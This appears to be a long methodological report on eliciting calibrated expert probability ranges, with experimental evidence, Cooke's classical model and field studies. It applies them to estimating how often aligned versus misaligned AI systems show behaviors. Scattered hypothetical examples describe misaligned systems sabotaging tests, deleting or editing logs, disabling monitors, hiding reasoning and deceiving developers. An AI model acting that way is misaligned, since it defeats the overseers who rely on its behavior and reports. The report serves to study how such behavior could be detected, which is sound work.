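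If people give useful guesses whatever confidence level the experimenter names, their intervals should be too narrow at high levels and too wide at low ones. Some evidence supports this. Budescu and Du found in 2007 that 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals about right and 50% intervals too wide. In the comments on Dorst and Mandelkern's post, the author reports hearing from Don Moore, a leading researcher on overconfidence, about unpublished findings that 20% intervals are also too wide.

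Park and Budescu describe another objection in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*. Researchers usually measure coverage by pooling a person's answers to many different questions, and this has led some, including Glaser, Langer and Weber, to doubt whether overconfidence exists at all.

The philosophers are probably right that "overconfident" is often the wrong word for the person. But an organizer who puts a supposed 90% interval into Bayes' rule has the same problem whether the expert was arrogant or trying to be helpful. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. If a conversational habit is the whole cause, better questions should remove the problem entirely, but in most experiments they have removed only part of it. The better method in Dorst and Mandelkern's example reached 57%, which was still 23 points short. Training might help with the rest. Feedback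 reduced the misses in Alpert and Raiffa's work but left far too many, and Hanea and colleagues know of no formal study that shows training and feedback to be effective in structured protocols, apart from some work on undergraduates.

### The four-step question

In the best-known attempt to improve the question, experts choose their own level of confidence. They give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues compared this four-step question with a three-step question that fixes the confidence level in advance (*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, 2010).

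In two studies by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health specialists predicted rates of infectious disease, and in a third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across all three studies, 80% intervals from the four-step question contained the truth 68.1% of the time. This is much better than in earlier work, but that work used different people and questions. The second and third studies compared the four-step question directly with the three-step question, and the four-step question did better by 0.61 standard deviations. The confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or close to zero.

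Psychologists later tested a version of the four-step question online with larger groups. Their three experiments included 550 people, after they excluded more than half of their recruits, many for inattention or incoherent answers. Some questions asked what percentage of other participants had done things such as pet a cat in the last three days, which is about the closest a laboratory study has come to asking for an AI's behavior rate. For these questions, 80% intervals contained the right answer between 59% and 72% of the time, depending on the experiment and the order of the steps. An AI panel that used the four-step question would therefore probably still give ranges that are too narrow, though less so than usual.

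These experiments also tested whether to ask for the best guess before or after the interval. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend asking for the lowest and highest values first, so that experts consider extreme cases and don't cling to their best guess. Block and Harper, however, had found that writing down a best guess first improved calibration. The order made no detectable difference to the width or coverage of the intervals in any of the three online experiments. Best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came last, by about 0.29 standard deviations across the experiments.

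### Rescaling the answers

When experts choose their own confidence levels, their ranges aren't directly comparable, so organizers convert them to a common level. Hemming and colleagues multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by S/C, where S is the common level and C is the expert's stated confidence.

Suppose an expert says that a model will show a behavior in at least 5% and at most 30% of runs, with a best guess of 10%, and is 60% sure of the range. These numbers are invented. To convert this to a 90% interval, multiply the distances by 90/60, or 1.5:

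- lower end: 10 − (10 − 5) × 1.5 = 2.5%
- upper end: 10 + (30 − 10) × 1.5 = 40%

The formula assumes that the probability inside the interval grows in proportion to its width. This is true if the expert's belief is spread evenly on each side of the best guess, up to a limit beyond which the probability is zero. In the example, an interval 1/0.6 times as wide as the original would contain 100% of the probability, which implies that the expert is certain the rate is below about 43%. Few people who are only 60% sure of 5% to 30% would agree with that. If the belief instead follows a bell curve on each side, with a longer tail above, the distances from the best guess to the bounds grow by a factor of about 1.95, and the 90% interval is roughly 0.2% to 49%. Applying the formula on a logarithmic scale gives about 3.5% to 52%.

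Hemming and colleagues use the simple formula mainly to draw graphs for the experts' discussion. They report that fitting smoother distributions makes little difference to the graphs, and they encourage experts to correct a rescaled range that doesn't match their beliefs. That is reasonable for a graph, but the lower end of the range matters a lot in Bayes' rule, and here it varies from 0.2% to 3.5% depending on the assumption. If this were the likelihood range for aligned systems, the choice of assumption would change the largest possible likelihood ratio by a factor of about 15.

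Rare behaviors make this worse. If the expert had said 1%, 5% and 20% with the same confidence, the rescaled lower end would be −1%. Hemming and colleagues cut such values off at the boundary, which here is 0%. A likelihood of zero for aligned systems makes the likelihood ratio infinite. The rescaled range would then include the possibility that a single occurrence proves misalignment, even though the expert's lowest plausible value was 1%. Rescaling on a logarithmic scale avoids a lower end of zero. The interval score also assumes that the ends of the range are the 5th and 95th percentiles, which the rescaled ends may not be.

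The method needs a measurable quantity. For the probability of a one-off event, Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth step, because experts would have to say how confident they are in their own degree of belief. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) follows this protocol for expert estimates of AI risk.

### Asking about every value

Researchers can also ask people to spread their probability over all possible answers. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010), Haran, Moore and Morewedge divided the full range of outcomes into bins and asked people how likely each bin was to contain the truth. Intervals derived from these answers were less overprecise than 90% intervals that people gave directly. People who used the bins first also considered a wider range of values when they later gave intervals directly.

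Hu and Simmons (2023) doubted the general idea that such distributions reduce overconfidence, because earlier comparisons had changed several things at once. They ran ten studies without those confounds, in which people predicted outcomes such as sports results and then said how confident they were. To Hu and Simmons's surprise, filling in a distribution first usually increased overconfidence. They measured confidence in a prediction, not the coverage of an interval, so their result doesn't directly refute the earlier one, but it is a good reason to test the method on researchers before relying on it.

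*More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer tool that has people make repeated choices instead of stating numbers, then works out which range is consistent with those choices. In four experiments, the tool greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight methods that asked for values directly, and it produced more accurate best guesses. To estimate a behavior rate, a researcher could repeatedly choose which of two rates seems closer to the truth. Nobody seems to have tried this for AI behavior.

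### Confusing the two conditional probabilities

These experiments all concern one unknown quantity, but a likelihood is a conditional probability, so people can also mistakenly give the reverse conditional probability. David Eddy described an example in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (1982). Doctors read that 1% of a group of women had breast cancer, that a mammogram detected 79% of cancers, and that it gave a false alarm for about 10% of women without cancer. The probability of cancer after a positive result is about 8%, but most of the doctors put it near 75%, close to the probability of a positive result given cancer.

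The reverse mistake could ruin an elicitation. As an invented example, suppose a researcher thinks that 10% of systems are misaligned, and that a misaligned system would sabotage a test in 2% of runs and an aligned system in 0.01%. A system that sabotages the test is then about 96% likely to be misaligned. If the researcher answers 96% instead of 2% when asked how likely a misaligned system is to sabotage the test, a single act of sabotage will look like 48 times stronger evidence of misalignment than it should. A run without sabotage will also be too reassuring. It should lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 9.8%, but with the wrong likelihood it lowers it to about 0.4%. The mistake seems easy to make with a behavior as alarming as sabotage.

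People solve such problems more often when the problems are stated as counts of cases. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) found that people reasoned correctly in 16% of problems stated as probabilities and 46% of problems stated as frequencies. Hemming and colleagues also recommend frequency wording. A panel could ask, "Of 1,000 misaligned systems that take this test once, how many will sabotage it?" Because people still reasoned incorrectly in more than half of the frequency problems, organizers should also check the experts' written reasoning for this mistake.

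People also neglect the rival hypothesis. In *Pseudodiagnosticity* (1979), Doherty, Mynatt and colleagues asked participants which of two islands a pot had come from and let them choose which facts to see about each island's pottery. Knowing that most pots on one island have curved handles doesn't help without knowing how common they are on the other. Yet many participants kept looking up facts about the island they already favored. Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi later argued that some of these choices are sensible, since people may have their own expectations about the figure they didn't look up.

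Alignment researchers could do the same if their work focuses on what a misaligned system would do. They would then know in detail why a schemer might delete a log file but have only a vague idea of how often a harmless coding agent does it. Since the range for aligned systems often contributes most of the uncertainty, organizers should ask for that range first and require reasons for it.

### Lists, bins and published figures

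How an event is described also affects how likely people judge it to be. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked people how likely a death was to have natural causes. The average answer was 58%, but when others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. But Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people judged a category less likely when it was described with atypical examples than when it was described without examples.

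If a questionnaire replaces "undermines its monitoring" with "disables the monitor, edits the logs or hides its reasoning", and this raises both likelihoods by the same factor, the likelihood ratio doesn't change. But a list that raises only one likelihood can bias the posterior. In the earlier example with likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.05, the ratio was 8 and the posterior about 47%. If a list of innocent explanations, such as a misread instruction, raised the second likelihood to 0.1, the posterior would fall to about 31%. The higher likelihood could be right, because the list may remind experts of real possibilities. Still, the organizers should describe the behavior identically in both questions and decide in advance whether to list explanations for both hypotheses or for neither.

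People tend to overlook possibilities that a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. People gave about 8% of the probability to the category "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major branches, that category should have risen to about 47%, but people gave it only 14%. A panel that lists three motives for sabotage and then "other" should expect people to give "other" too little probability.

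People also tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they see, so the choice of bins can change the answers the method with bins produces. With five equal bins from 0% to 100%, an expert who spread probability evenly would give an 80% chance that a behavior rate exceeds 20%. With bins of 0% to 1%, 1% to 10% and 10% to 100%, the same expert would give only a 33% chance that it exceeds 10%. Haran and colleagues found that their method kept its advantage in coverage with different ranges and bin sizes, but this doesn't show that the answers themselves stay the same. The bins may even reduce overprecision partly by leading people to put some probability in every bin.

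People's estimates can shift toward a number they saw beforehand, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a rigged wheel in front of participants and then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Unlike many results in psychology, anchoring has replicated well, including in a large 2014 project with 36 samples.

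A published behavior rate is a more tempting anchor than a number from a wheel, because it is partly relevant. If a questionnaire mentions that Claude Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21% of runs, experts should take this into account for a similar test and mostly ignore it for a very different one. Hemming and colleagues warn that experts anchor even on irrelevant figures in background material, and advise withholding the material until experts have given their first private answers. Researchers who work in the field will already know the best-known figures, so withholding the material can reduce anchoring but not eliminate it.

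### Why widening is not enough

Overprecision makes ranges too short, while anchoring, partition effects and unbalanced lists can move both ends in the same direction. Widening a range helps with overprecision but can be useless or harmful when both ends have shifted. Suppose an expert says that aligned systems show a behavior in 1% to 4% of runs, and the true rate is 20%. Doubling the width on a logarithmic scale gives 0.5% to 8%, which still misses the true rate. If the likelihood for misaligned systems is 0.4, the expert's range of likelihood ratios changes from 10–40 to 5–80. The correct ratio is 2, so most of the ratios added by widening are even more wrong.

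Calibration questions can help distinguish the two problems. If an expert's ranges miss about equally often on both sides, they are probably too narrow, and if they nearly always miss on the same side, something has shifted them. If the whole panel saw the same figure or list and it shifted everyone's answers the same way, averaging the answers won't remove the shift. Organizers could look for such a shift by giving different wordings to two random halves of the panel, but with five to twelve experts they would detect only a very large effect. Testing the wordings beforehand on a few hundred people outside the panel would be better.

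## Expert panels scored on questions with known answers

Most laboratory evidence on ranges comes from students and online volunteers. But professionals have given ranges on questions from their own fields in more than a hundred studies that used the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. The model gives more weight on the target questions to experts who do well on calibration questions, whose answers are known. It is named after classical hypothesis testing because it treats each expert's stated probabilities as a hypothesis and checks it against the known answers.

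### The accuracy score

For each question, an expert gives the two ends of a 90% interval, which are the 5% and 95% quantiles, and the median, or 50% quantile. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, then over many questions the truth will land in these bins in the proportions

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

After N calibration questions, the organizers work out the share of true answers that landed in each bin, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄), and measure how far these shares are from p:

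I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

An empty bin adds nothing to the sum, and the total is zero only if the shares match exactly. Even an expert whose probabilities are right will usually show some mismatch by chance. For such an expert, if the questions are independent and N is large, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The accuracy score is the probability that a value drawn from this distribution would be at least as large as the expert's value of 2N × I(s, p). A score near 0 means that chance is a poor explanation for the mismatch. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, calls this score "statistical accuracy" rather than "calibration" because engineers take "calibration" to mean adjusting an instrument.

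Two invented experts, Ann and Ben, answer ten calibration questions:

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | 2N × I | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Ann | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 21.1 | 0.0001 |

For Ann, I is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or about 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. Two of Ann's ten intervals missed the true answer, which could easily happen by chance, while seven of Ben's missed.

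The score also picks up errors that coverage doesn't. An expert whose ten intervals all contained the truth, but whose medians were all too low, would have 100% coverage and an accuracy score of 0.001. Catching such errors is useful if a well-known published figure has pulled someone's answers in one direction.

Cooke tests all the answers together because adding up separate scores can hide a pattern. Suppose a forecaster gives a coin a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 tosses. The Brier score is 0.25 on every toss, so the total is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. A test based on the overall share of heads would give the forecaster a score of practically zero if all 100 tosses landed heads.

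### Information, weights and the pooled answer

An expert could be accurate by giving very wide ranges, so the classical model also scores how informative the ranges are, whether or not the expert was right. For each question, the organizers take the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, if they know it, and usually extend it by 10% of its width at each end. They compare the expert's distribution with a background distribution, which is normally uniform over this interval. If rᵢ is the share of the interval that bin i covers, the information score for the question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ). The expert's overall information score is the average across questions.

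If the panel's values for one behavior rate run from 10% to 90%, the extended interval is 2% to 98%. If Ann's quantiles are 20%, 35% and 60%, her information score is 0.55. If Ben's are 48%, 50% and 52%, his is 2.54. Ben's range is a tenth as wide as Ann's, but his score is less than five times hers. Cooke intended the score to change this slowly with width. In a typical panel, information scores differ by less than a factor of three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so accuracy mostly decides the weights. For rare behaviors, the background should be uniform on a logarithmic scale, which Cooke recommends whenever experts think in orders of magnitude.

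An expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score times their information score, or zero if the accuracy score is below a cutoff. If Ann's average information score is 0.55 and Ben's is 2.54, the products are about 0.46 and 0.00025, so without a cutoff Ben gets about 0.05% of the weight. He can't realistically catch up by giving narrower ranges. Halving the width of every range raises his information score by only about 0.62, so he would have to do it more than 7,000 times to match Ann, even if his accuracy score fell no further. With a cutoff, he gets no weight however narrow his ranges are. Organizers can set the cutoff at 0.05 or 0.01, or have a computer choose the one that gives the weighted panel the best score, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

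With a cutoff, experts maximize their expected weight in the long run by reporting their true beliefs, but this guarantee covers only their average probabilities across the questions. With 20 questions, an expert who cared more about weight than honesty could exploit that by giving one range that is certainly too high, one that is certainly too low, and 18 very wide ranges, half with medians certainly too high and half with medians certainly too low. The true answers would then fill the bins in the proportions 1, 9, 9, 1 and earn a perfect accuracy score, while an honest, well-calibrated expert averages about 0.5. The wide ranges could still score as informative. In Ann and Ben's example, quantiles of 10%, 88% and 90% have an information score of 1.07, nearly twice Ann's. Written reasons are some protection, because the expert would have to invent reasons for absurd medians.

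The organizers answer a target question by averaging the experts' whole distributions using the weights. They can then read the ends of a 90% interval off the pooled distribution. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, consider it a severe mistake to average the ends of the experts' intervals instead. If one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, where neither expert thinks the truth is likely to be. Averaging the distributions gives a range of nearly 0 to 11.

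Single estimates are also less accurate when experts' medians are averaged than when their distributions are pooled. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of the pooled distribution was close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across 570 such predictions, averaging the experts' medians gave an error 1.46 times as large as pooling their distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as pooling them with performance weights. Most of the improvement came from pooling, and performance weights added relatively little.

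All of this requires the ends of each range to be quantiles. An expert who gives lower and upper probabilities for a one-off event hasn't provided a distribution to pool.

### A volcano on Montserrat

In 1976, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe showed signs of an eruption, and the authorities evacuated many people for several months. The eruption never came, and the scientists quarreled in public over their advice. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, says this led him and Gordon Woo to suggest the classical model for volcanic crises. Soon after they suggested it, in July 1995, the Soufrière Hills volcano, which takes up a third of the small island of Montserrat, became active after 400 years of quiet. The scientists monitoring it disagreed widely about what it would do next.

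In the first weeks of the crisis, the organizers hastily wrote a small set of calibration questions. One was about the percentage of deaths worldwide caused by pyroclastic flows (fast avalanches of very hot gas and ash), and another was about the cost of a well-known evacuation. Aspinall says the questions were meant to test judgment about hazards more than scholarship. Over the next decade, nearly all of the more than 70 scientists and technicians who worked at the observatory answered them.

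The highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. The software can reduce such ratios by calculating the accuracy scores as if there had been fewer questions. Halving the number of questions in the calculation reduced the ratio to 174, and cutting it to a third reduced the ratio to 27. In the invented case, halving the number raises Ben's accuracy score from 0.0001 to 0.014 and Ann's from 0.83 to 0.93. Aspinall found that the people who commission such studies often accept smaller ratios more readily. Smaller ratios also make the pooled ranges wider, because the less accurate experts count for more.

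For the target questions, the team drew an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever the eruption could go more than one way. The scientists gave a probability for each branch, such as the lava dome collapsing or pyroclastic flows reaching the north or west of the island, and repeated the exercise as the eruption went on. Each probability had a 90% range. The team usually left the ranges off the public diagrams but used them in simulations of how many people might die. These simulations could show, for instance, how much moving the exclusion zone boundary would reduce the risk.

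Aspinall reports that the volcanologists were pleased with the method. Answering semi-privately made it easier for them to say what they really thought when lives were at stake. Local technicians, whom a more hierarchical team would probably have ignored, also had a say. But the volcanologists' satisfaction doesn't show that the probabilities were accurate. Aspinall acknowledges that an expert's score is harder to justify for volcanic hazards than in a field like meteorology, and lists the need for a specialist facilitator as a drawback.

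Cooke wants experts to agree in advance to accept the pooled result as the group's answer, though none of them has to believe it personally. He calls this "rational consensus" in an interview with Nane and Hanea (2021) in *Building on Foundations*. Anyone who later rejects the result has to show that the procedure broke its own rules or could be improved. A panel on AI behavior could benefit from such an agreement, because the pooled likelihoods may be awkward for the experts' employers.

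### Performance weights against equal weights

The method has barely changed since Cooke introduced it, so results from different studies can be compared. Cooke's 2022 data cover 58 studies since 2006, with 615 experts and 693 calibration questions, on subjects including ice sheets, foodborne disease and invasive fish.

About three-quarters of the 530 individual experts whom Cooke and colleagues reviewed had accuracy scores low enough to reject their probabilities at the 5% level, a test that only about 5% of well-calibrated experts should fail. Intervals that are too narrow would explain much of this. An expert whose intervals miss the true value on five of ten questions, with bin counts of 3, 3, 2 and 2, scores only 0.014, below the 0.05 cutoff.

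Experts on the same panel also differed in accuracy. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies and found that the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

If experts differ this much, weighting them by performance should help. In 53 of Cooke's 58 studies, performance weights gave the panel a higher product of accuracy and information than equal weights did. But these comparisons tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to earlier comparisons by Cooke and Louis Goossens, and adds that they measured success with the same formula that set the weights.

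Robert Clemen proposed a harder test in 2008. It removes one calibration question, computes the weights from the rest, checks how well the weighted panel predicts the missing answer, and repeats for every question. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of the 14 studies Clemen tried, which could easily be luck.

Colson and Cooke argue that Clemen's test is biased against performance weights. Suppose Ann gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, Ben gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. They deserve equal weights, so the panel's probability for tails is 50%. If we remove one tail, the remaining tosses have more heads than tails, and Ann gets four times Ben's weight. The panel then gives the removed tail a probability of only 32%. Similarly, if we remove a head, the panel gives it a probability of only 32%.

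This argument is weaker than it looks, because its example assumes a perfectly balanced sequence. Scoring the removed tosses one at a time does correctly measure, on average over all the sequences a fair coin can produce, how well weights based on the other tosses predict a new one. If the predictions are bad, the weights are unstable. This doesn't strictly hold for Cooke's accuracy score, which pools the predictions, but the example doesn't show that Clemen's result was mainly an artifact.

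Later tests held out more questions. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every way of splitting each study's calibration questions into one set for computing the weights and another for testing them. Performance weights did better in 45 of 62 studies. Colson and Cooke applied the same code to their 33 newer studies, and performance weights did better in 23. They also proposed looking only at splits that use 80% of the questions to compute the weights, since smaller sets distinguish poorly between experts. On that measure, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, and Cooke and colleagues later found the same in 42 of 49.

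Performance weights had a smaller advantage over equal weights on new questions. In the 33 studies, the product of accuracy and information was typically 3.4 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights when the same questions were used to set and test the weights, but only 1.4 times as high on held-out questions. In a study labeled San Diego, performance weights did better than equal weights on the original questions but worse on held-out questions for every size of split.

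The remaining advantage of performance weights comes from narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, performance weights were slightly less accurate on held-out questions than equal weights, with average accuracy scores of 0.43 and 0.54, but their higher information scores made up for this. In Colson and Cooke's data, information was about twice as high with performance weights, which corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% intervals.

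Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how the ranges will be used. Suppose a panel judges how often an aligned system would show some behavior, and equal weights give 1% to 20% while performance weights give 2% to 10%. If a misaligned system would show the behavior 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio is between 2 and 40 with equal weights and between 4 and 20 with performance weights. The narrower range is more useful if it contains the true value, but a developer who would be badly hurt by overlooking a ratio of 2 might reasonably prefer equal weights.

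Cooke or his collaborators produced most of this evidence, and most of it uses his scores. In Eggstaff's tests, which included some 75 million predictions of held-out answers, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted median 74% of the time, a result that doesn't depend on Cooke's scores. Hanea and colleagues know of no well-powered experiment that compares the classical model with the other main protocols.

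### Are some experts reliably better?

Differences in experts' scores could be noise. An expert may have been tired, or may have happened to know about several of the calibration questions. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021) call this the random expert hypothesis and devised a test of it in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?* For each question, a computer shuffles the answers among the experts, so a scrambled expert might have Ann's answer to one question and Ben's to the next. This keeps all the answers but removes any lasting difference between experts. If the differences in scores were only noise, the real panel's scores should look like those of a typical scrambled panel.

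The original test covered 44 studies, with 1,000 scrambled panels for each. Cooke and colleagues repeated it with 49 studies. In 42 of them, the experts' average accuracy score was higher than the median scrambled panel's. In 20, it was higher than the scores of 95% of the scrambled panels, which noise alone would produce in only two or three studies. The random expert hypothesis may still be true in about a fifth of the studies.

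The worst scores in each panel were even harder to reproduce by shuffling than the best ones. Some people seem consistently bad at giving ranges, perhaps because they always make them too narrow. This suggests that organizers can be more confident about which experts should get little weight than about which single expert is best.

Performance weights can do worse than equal weights even when experts differ in skill, although Cooke and colleagues argue otherwise. If Ann is better than Ben but a ten-question test often ranks Ben above her, weighting by the test scores will often make the panel worse than equal weighting would. The shuffling test shows that the experts differ, but held-out questions are needed to check whether the weights measure those differences well enough.

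### Too few questions and too few experts

Panels usually use ten calibration questions, which Cooke acknowledges is enough to reveal only large differences. Statisticians usually want at least five expected observations in every bin, or at least one if they are lenient. With ten questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would average half an observation in each outer bin, so meeting the lenient standard would take 20 questions and meeting the usual one would take 100.

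Ten questions are a weak test of calibration. An expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time, with misses equally likely on either side, has about a 46% chance of scoring above a cutoff of 0.05. A perfectly calibrated expert has about a 97% chance. The cutoff therefore removes few well-calibrated experts but lets many overprecise ones through.

More questions would help, but *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that they take a lot of the experts' time. At 20 questions a day, a pace that Hanea and colleagues cite as reasonable, experts would spend a week on 100 calibration questions before reaching the target questions. Cooke defends using ten by arguing that experts on real panels usually differ so much that even a coarse test detects the differences.

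The small number of questions is a bigger problem when the weights are extreme. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues recomputed the weights for all 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Only eight experts ever got any weight, and seven of them ranged from none to all of the weight depending on which questions were left out. If the weights on an AI behavior panel were this sensitive, replacing three calibration questions could change the panel's result from one researcher's likelihoods to another's.

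Cooke replies that experts with zero weight still contribute, because the report includes their reasoning and their answers help set the interval for the information scores. He also says zero weight often means only that a smaller group already captures what they had to say. Concentrating the weight seems to work when the best expert is very good. In studies where one expert got all the weight, the product of accuracy and information on held-out questions was twice as high as with equal weights. In the other studies, it was 1.4 times as high.

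A panel of alignment researchers would be hard to defend if one expert ended up with all the weight, but organizers can spread the weight more evenly. In a British study of dam safety, organizers first limited the ratio between the highest and lowest weights to 100, then also tried requiring that at least six of the 11 experts keep some weight. The results changed only modestly. Organizers can also compute the weights separately for each question, so that experts who give a wide range on a topic they know little about lose some weight only on that topic.

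### Correlated questions

The accuracy score assumes that the calibration questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) examines what happens when they aren't. If several answers share a cause that turns out differently from what the field expected, the answers move toward the same bins for every expert. Earlier critics had objected that the weights depend on the choice of questions, but had not discussed this kind of dependence.

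Questions about AI behavior could easily have this problem. Suppose all ten are about how often the same new model will misbehave in different tests, and the model behaves much better than its predecessors. Most experts' estimates will then be too high on nearly every question. The score counts these as separate mistakes, although they are closer to one. An expert who happened to be optimistic about that model will get most of the weight, but may be no better than the others at judging the next model.

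The 2026 paper proposes a correction based on the design effect, which is the factor by which correlation reduces the effective number of observations. Under the standard formula for an average, ten questions count as about five independent ones if each pair has a correlation of 0.11. In the invented case, treating the ten questions as five reduces the ratio between Ann's and Ben's accuracy scores from about 8,400 to 65. Ann still gets nearly all the weight, but the evidence against Ben is much weaker. The organizers can't use the correction to distinguish skill from luck, so it would be better to ask about several models and several kinds of behavior.

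### Does skill carry over to the target questions?

Performance weights are justified only if the experts who do well on the calibration questions also do well on the target questions. Aspinall calls this a fundamental assumption of the model. Tests with held-out questions only partly support this assumption, because the held-out questions are also calibration questions, from the same field and the same session. Organizers rarely learn the answers to target questions soon enough to check. Cooke and colleagues recognize that the results might not extend beyond the calibration questions if the differences between experts came from something specific to those questions.

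Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, analyzed 6,761 forecasts with known answers and found that differences between questions accounted for more of the variation than differences between experts. A panel could therefore look reliable because its calibration questions were easy, and its score would be weak evidence of how it will do on harder ones.

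The choice of score matters too. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) applied five measures of accuracy to 6,864 estimates from 49 classical-model studies and found that the measures behave differently. According to Nane and Cooke, one popular alternative to Cooke's score barely changes when an expert's answers are consistently too high or too low.

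An expert's calibration probably carries over from questions with known answers to the target questions better than their knowledge does. Someone who always gives ranges that are too narrow is likely to do the same on the target questions. But a researcher who has run many tests of whether models sabotage code may predict the next such test very well and have no special insight into how often a misaligned system would try to deceive its developers.

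The usual answer to this objection is to make the calibration questions as similar to the target questions as possible. Cooke and colleagues suggest describing each target question as an experiment that someone could run in principle. This forces the organizers to say exactly what they are asking, and often reminds them of a similar experiment that someone has run but not published, which they can use as a calibration question.

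This works less well for the likelihoods that matter most, because nobody has a sample of naturally misaligned systems to test. The organizers still have to judge whether experts who predict ordinary models and model organisms well would also predict such systems well.

Equal weights don't avoid the problem, since using them means assuming that everyone's judgment is equally good on the target questions. But calibration questions are useful even with equal weights, because organizers can also use them to score the panel's pooled answer. In one of Cooke's 58 studies, labeled Spain, five experts answered ten questions. The pooled answer had an accuracy score of about 0.00001 with equal weights and 0.00004 with performance weights. The panel did badly under both weightings, which nobody would have known without the calibration questions.

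## Handwriting examiners and climate scientists asked for similar judgments

Calibration questions in most panels are about quantities like costs or death tolls. In two field studies, experts judged something closer to a likelihood. Handwriting examiners estimated how common certain handwriting features are, and climate scientists gave ranges for the probability of drastic events under stated amounts of warming.

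### How many people write a z with two strokes?

A handwriting examiner compares a disputed document with samples of a suspect's writing. Suppose both contain a printed lowercase z made with two strokes. If the suspect always writes a z this way and wrote the document, the feature was certain to appear. If someone else wrote it, the probability of the feature appearing is roughly the share of writers who have it. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1 divided by that share. A feature found in 1% of writers gives a ratio of 100, and one found in half of them gives 2.

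Without data, examiners have to judge these shares from experience. The US National Institute of Justice paid for a project to measure them, which Johnson, Vastrick and colleagues (2017) describe in *Measuring the Frequency Occurrence of Handwriting and Hand-Printing Characteristics*. The team began with about 2,500 features and threw out any on which three certified examiners disagreed even once. It then counted 786 features in 880 cursive and 839 printed samples, chosen to match the demographics of US adults. The writers were volunteers, because there is no list of all US writers to sample from at random.

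Martire, Growns and Navarro (2018), in *What do the experts know?*, got early access to measurements of how common certain handwriting features are. They collected estimates in the two weeks before those measurements were published. The participants were 18 handwriting specialists who do court work and 77 people with no training in handwriting analysis. Each saw pictures of 60 features and estimated what percentage of US adult writers have each one. The measured percentages clustered around 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99%, with 12 features in each group.

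The experts were off by 21 percentage points on average and the novices by 26. Even the best participant was off by 18.5. Martire and colleagues compare this with an error of 25 points for someone who answers 50% every time, which is correct only if the true shares are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With 12 features exactly at each of the five target values, always answering 50% gives an error of about 30 points, so the novices also had some knowledge, though not much.

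An average error in percentage points also hides the mistakes that matter most in court. In a hypothetical case, an examiner overestimates every feature's frequency by 20 percentage points. For a feature that half of writers have, the likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.4, which hardly matters. For a feature that 1% have, it falls from 100 to less than 5. If the document and the samples share three such features, and the features are independent, the correct combined ratio is a million and the examiner's is about 108.

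### Miscalibration and imprecision

People can get such questions wrong because their beliefs are systematically off or because their answers are erratic. To separate the two, Martire and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers that relates the true share to the share the person believes:

log-odds of believed share = δ × log-odds of true share + log-odds of c

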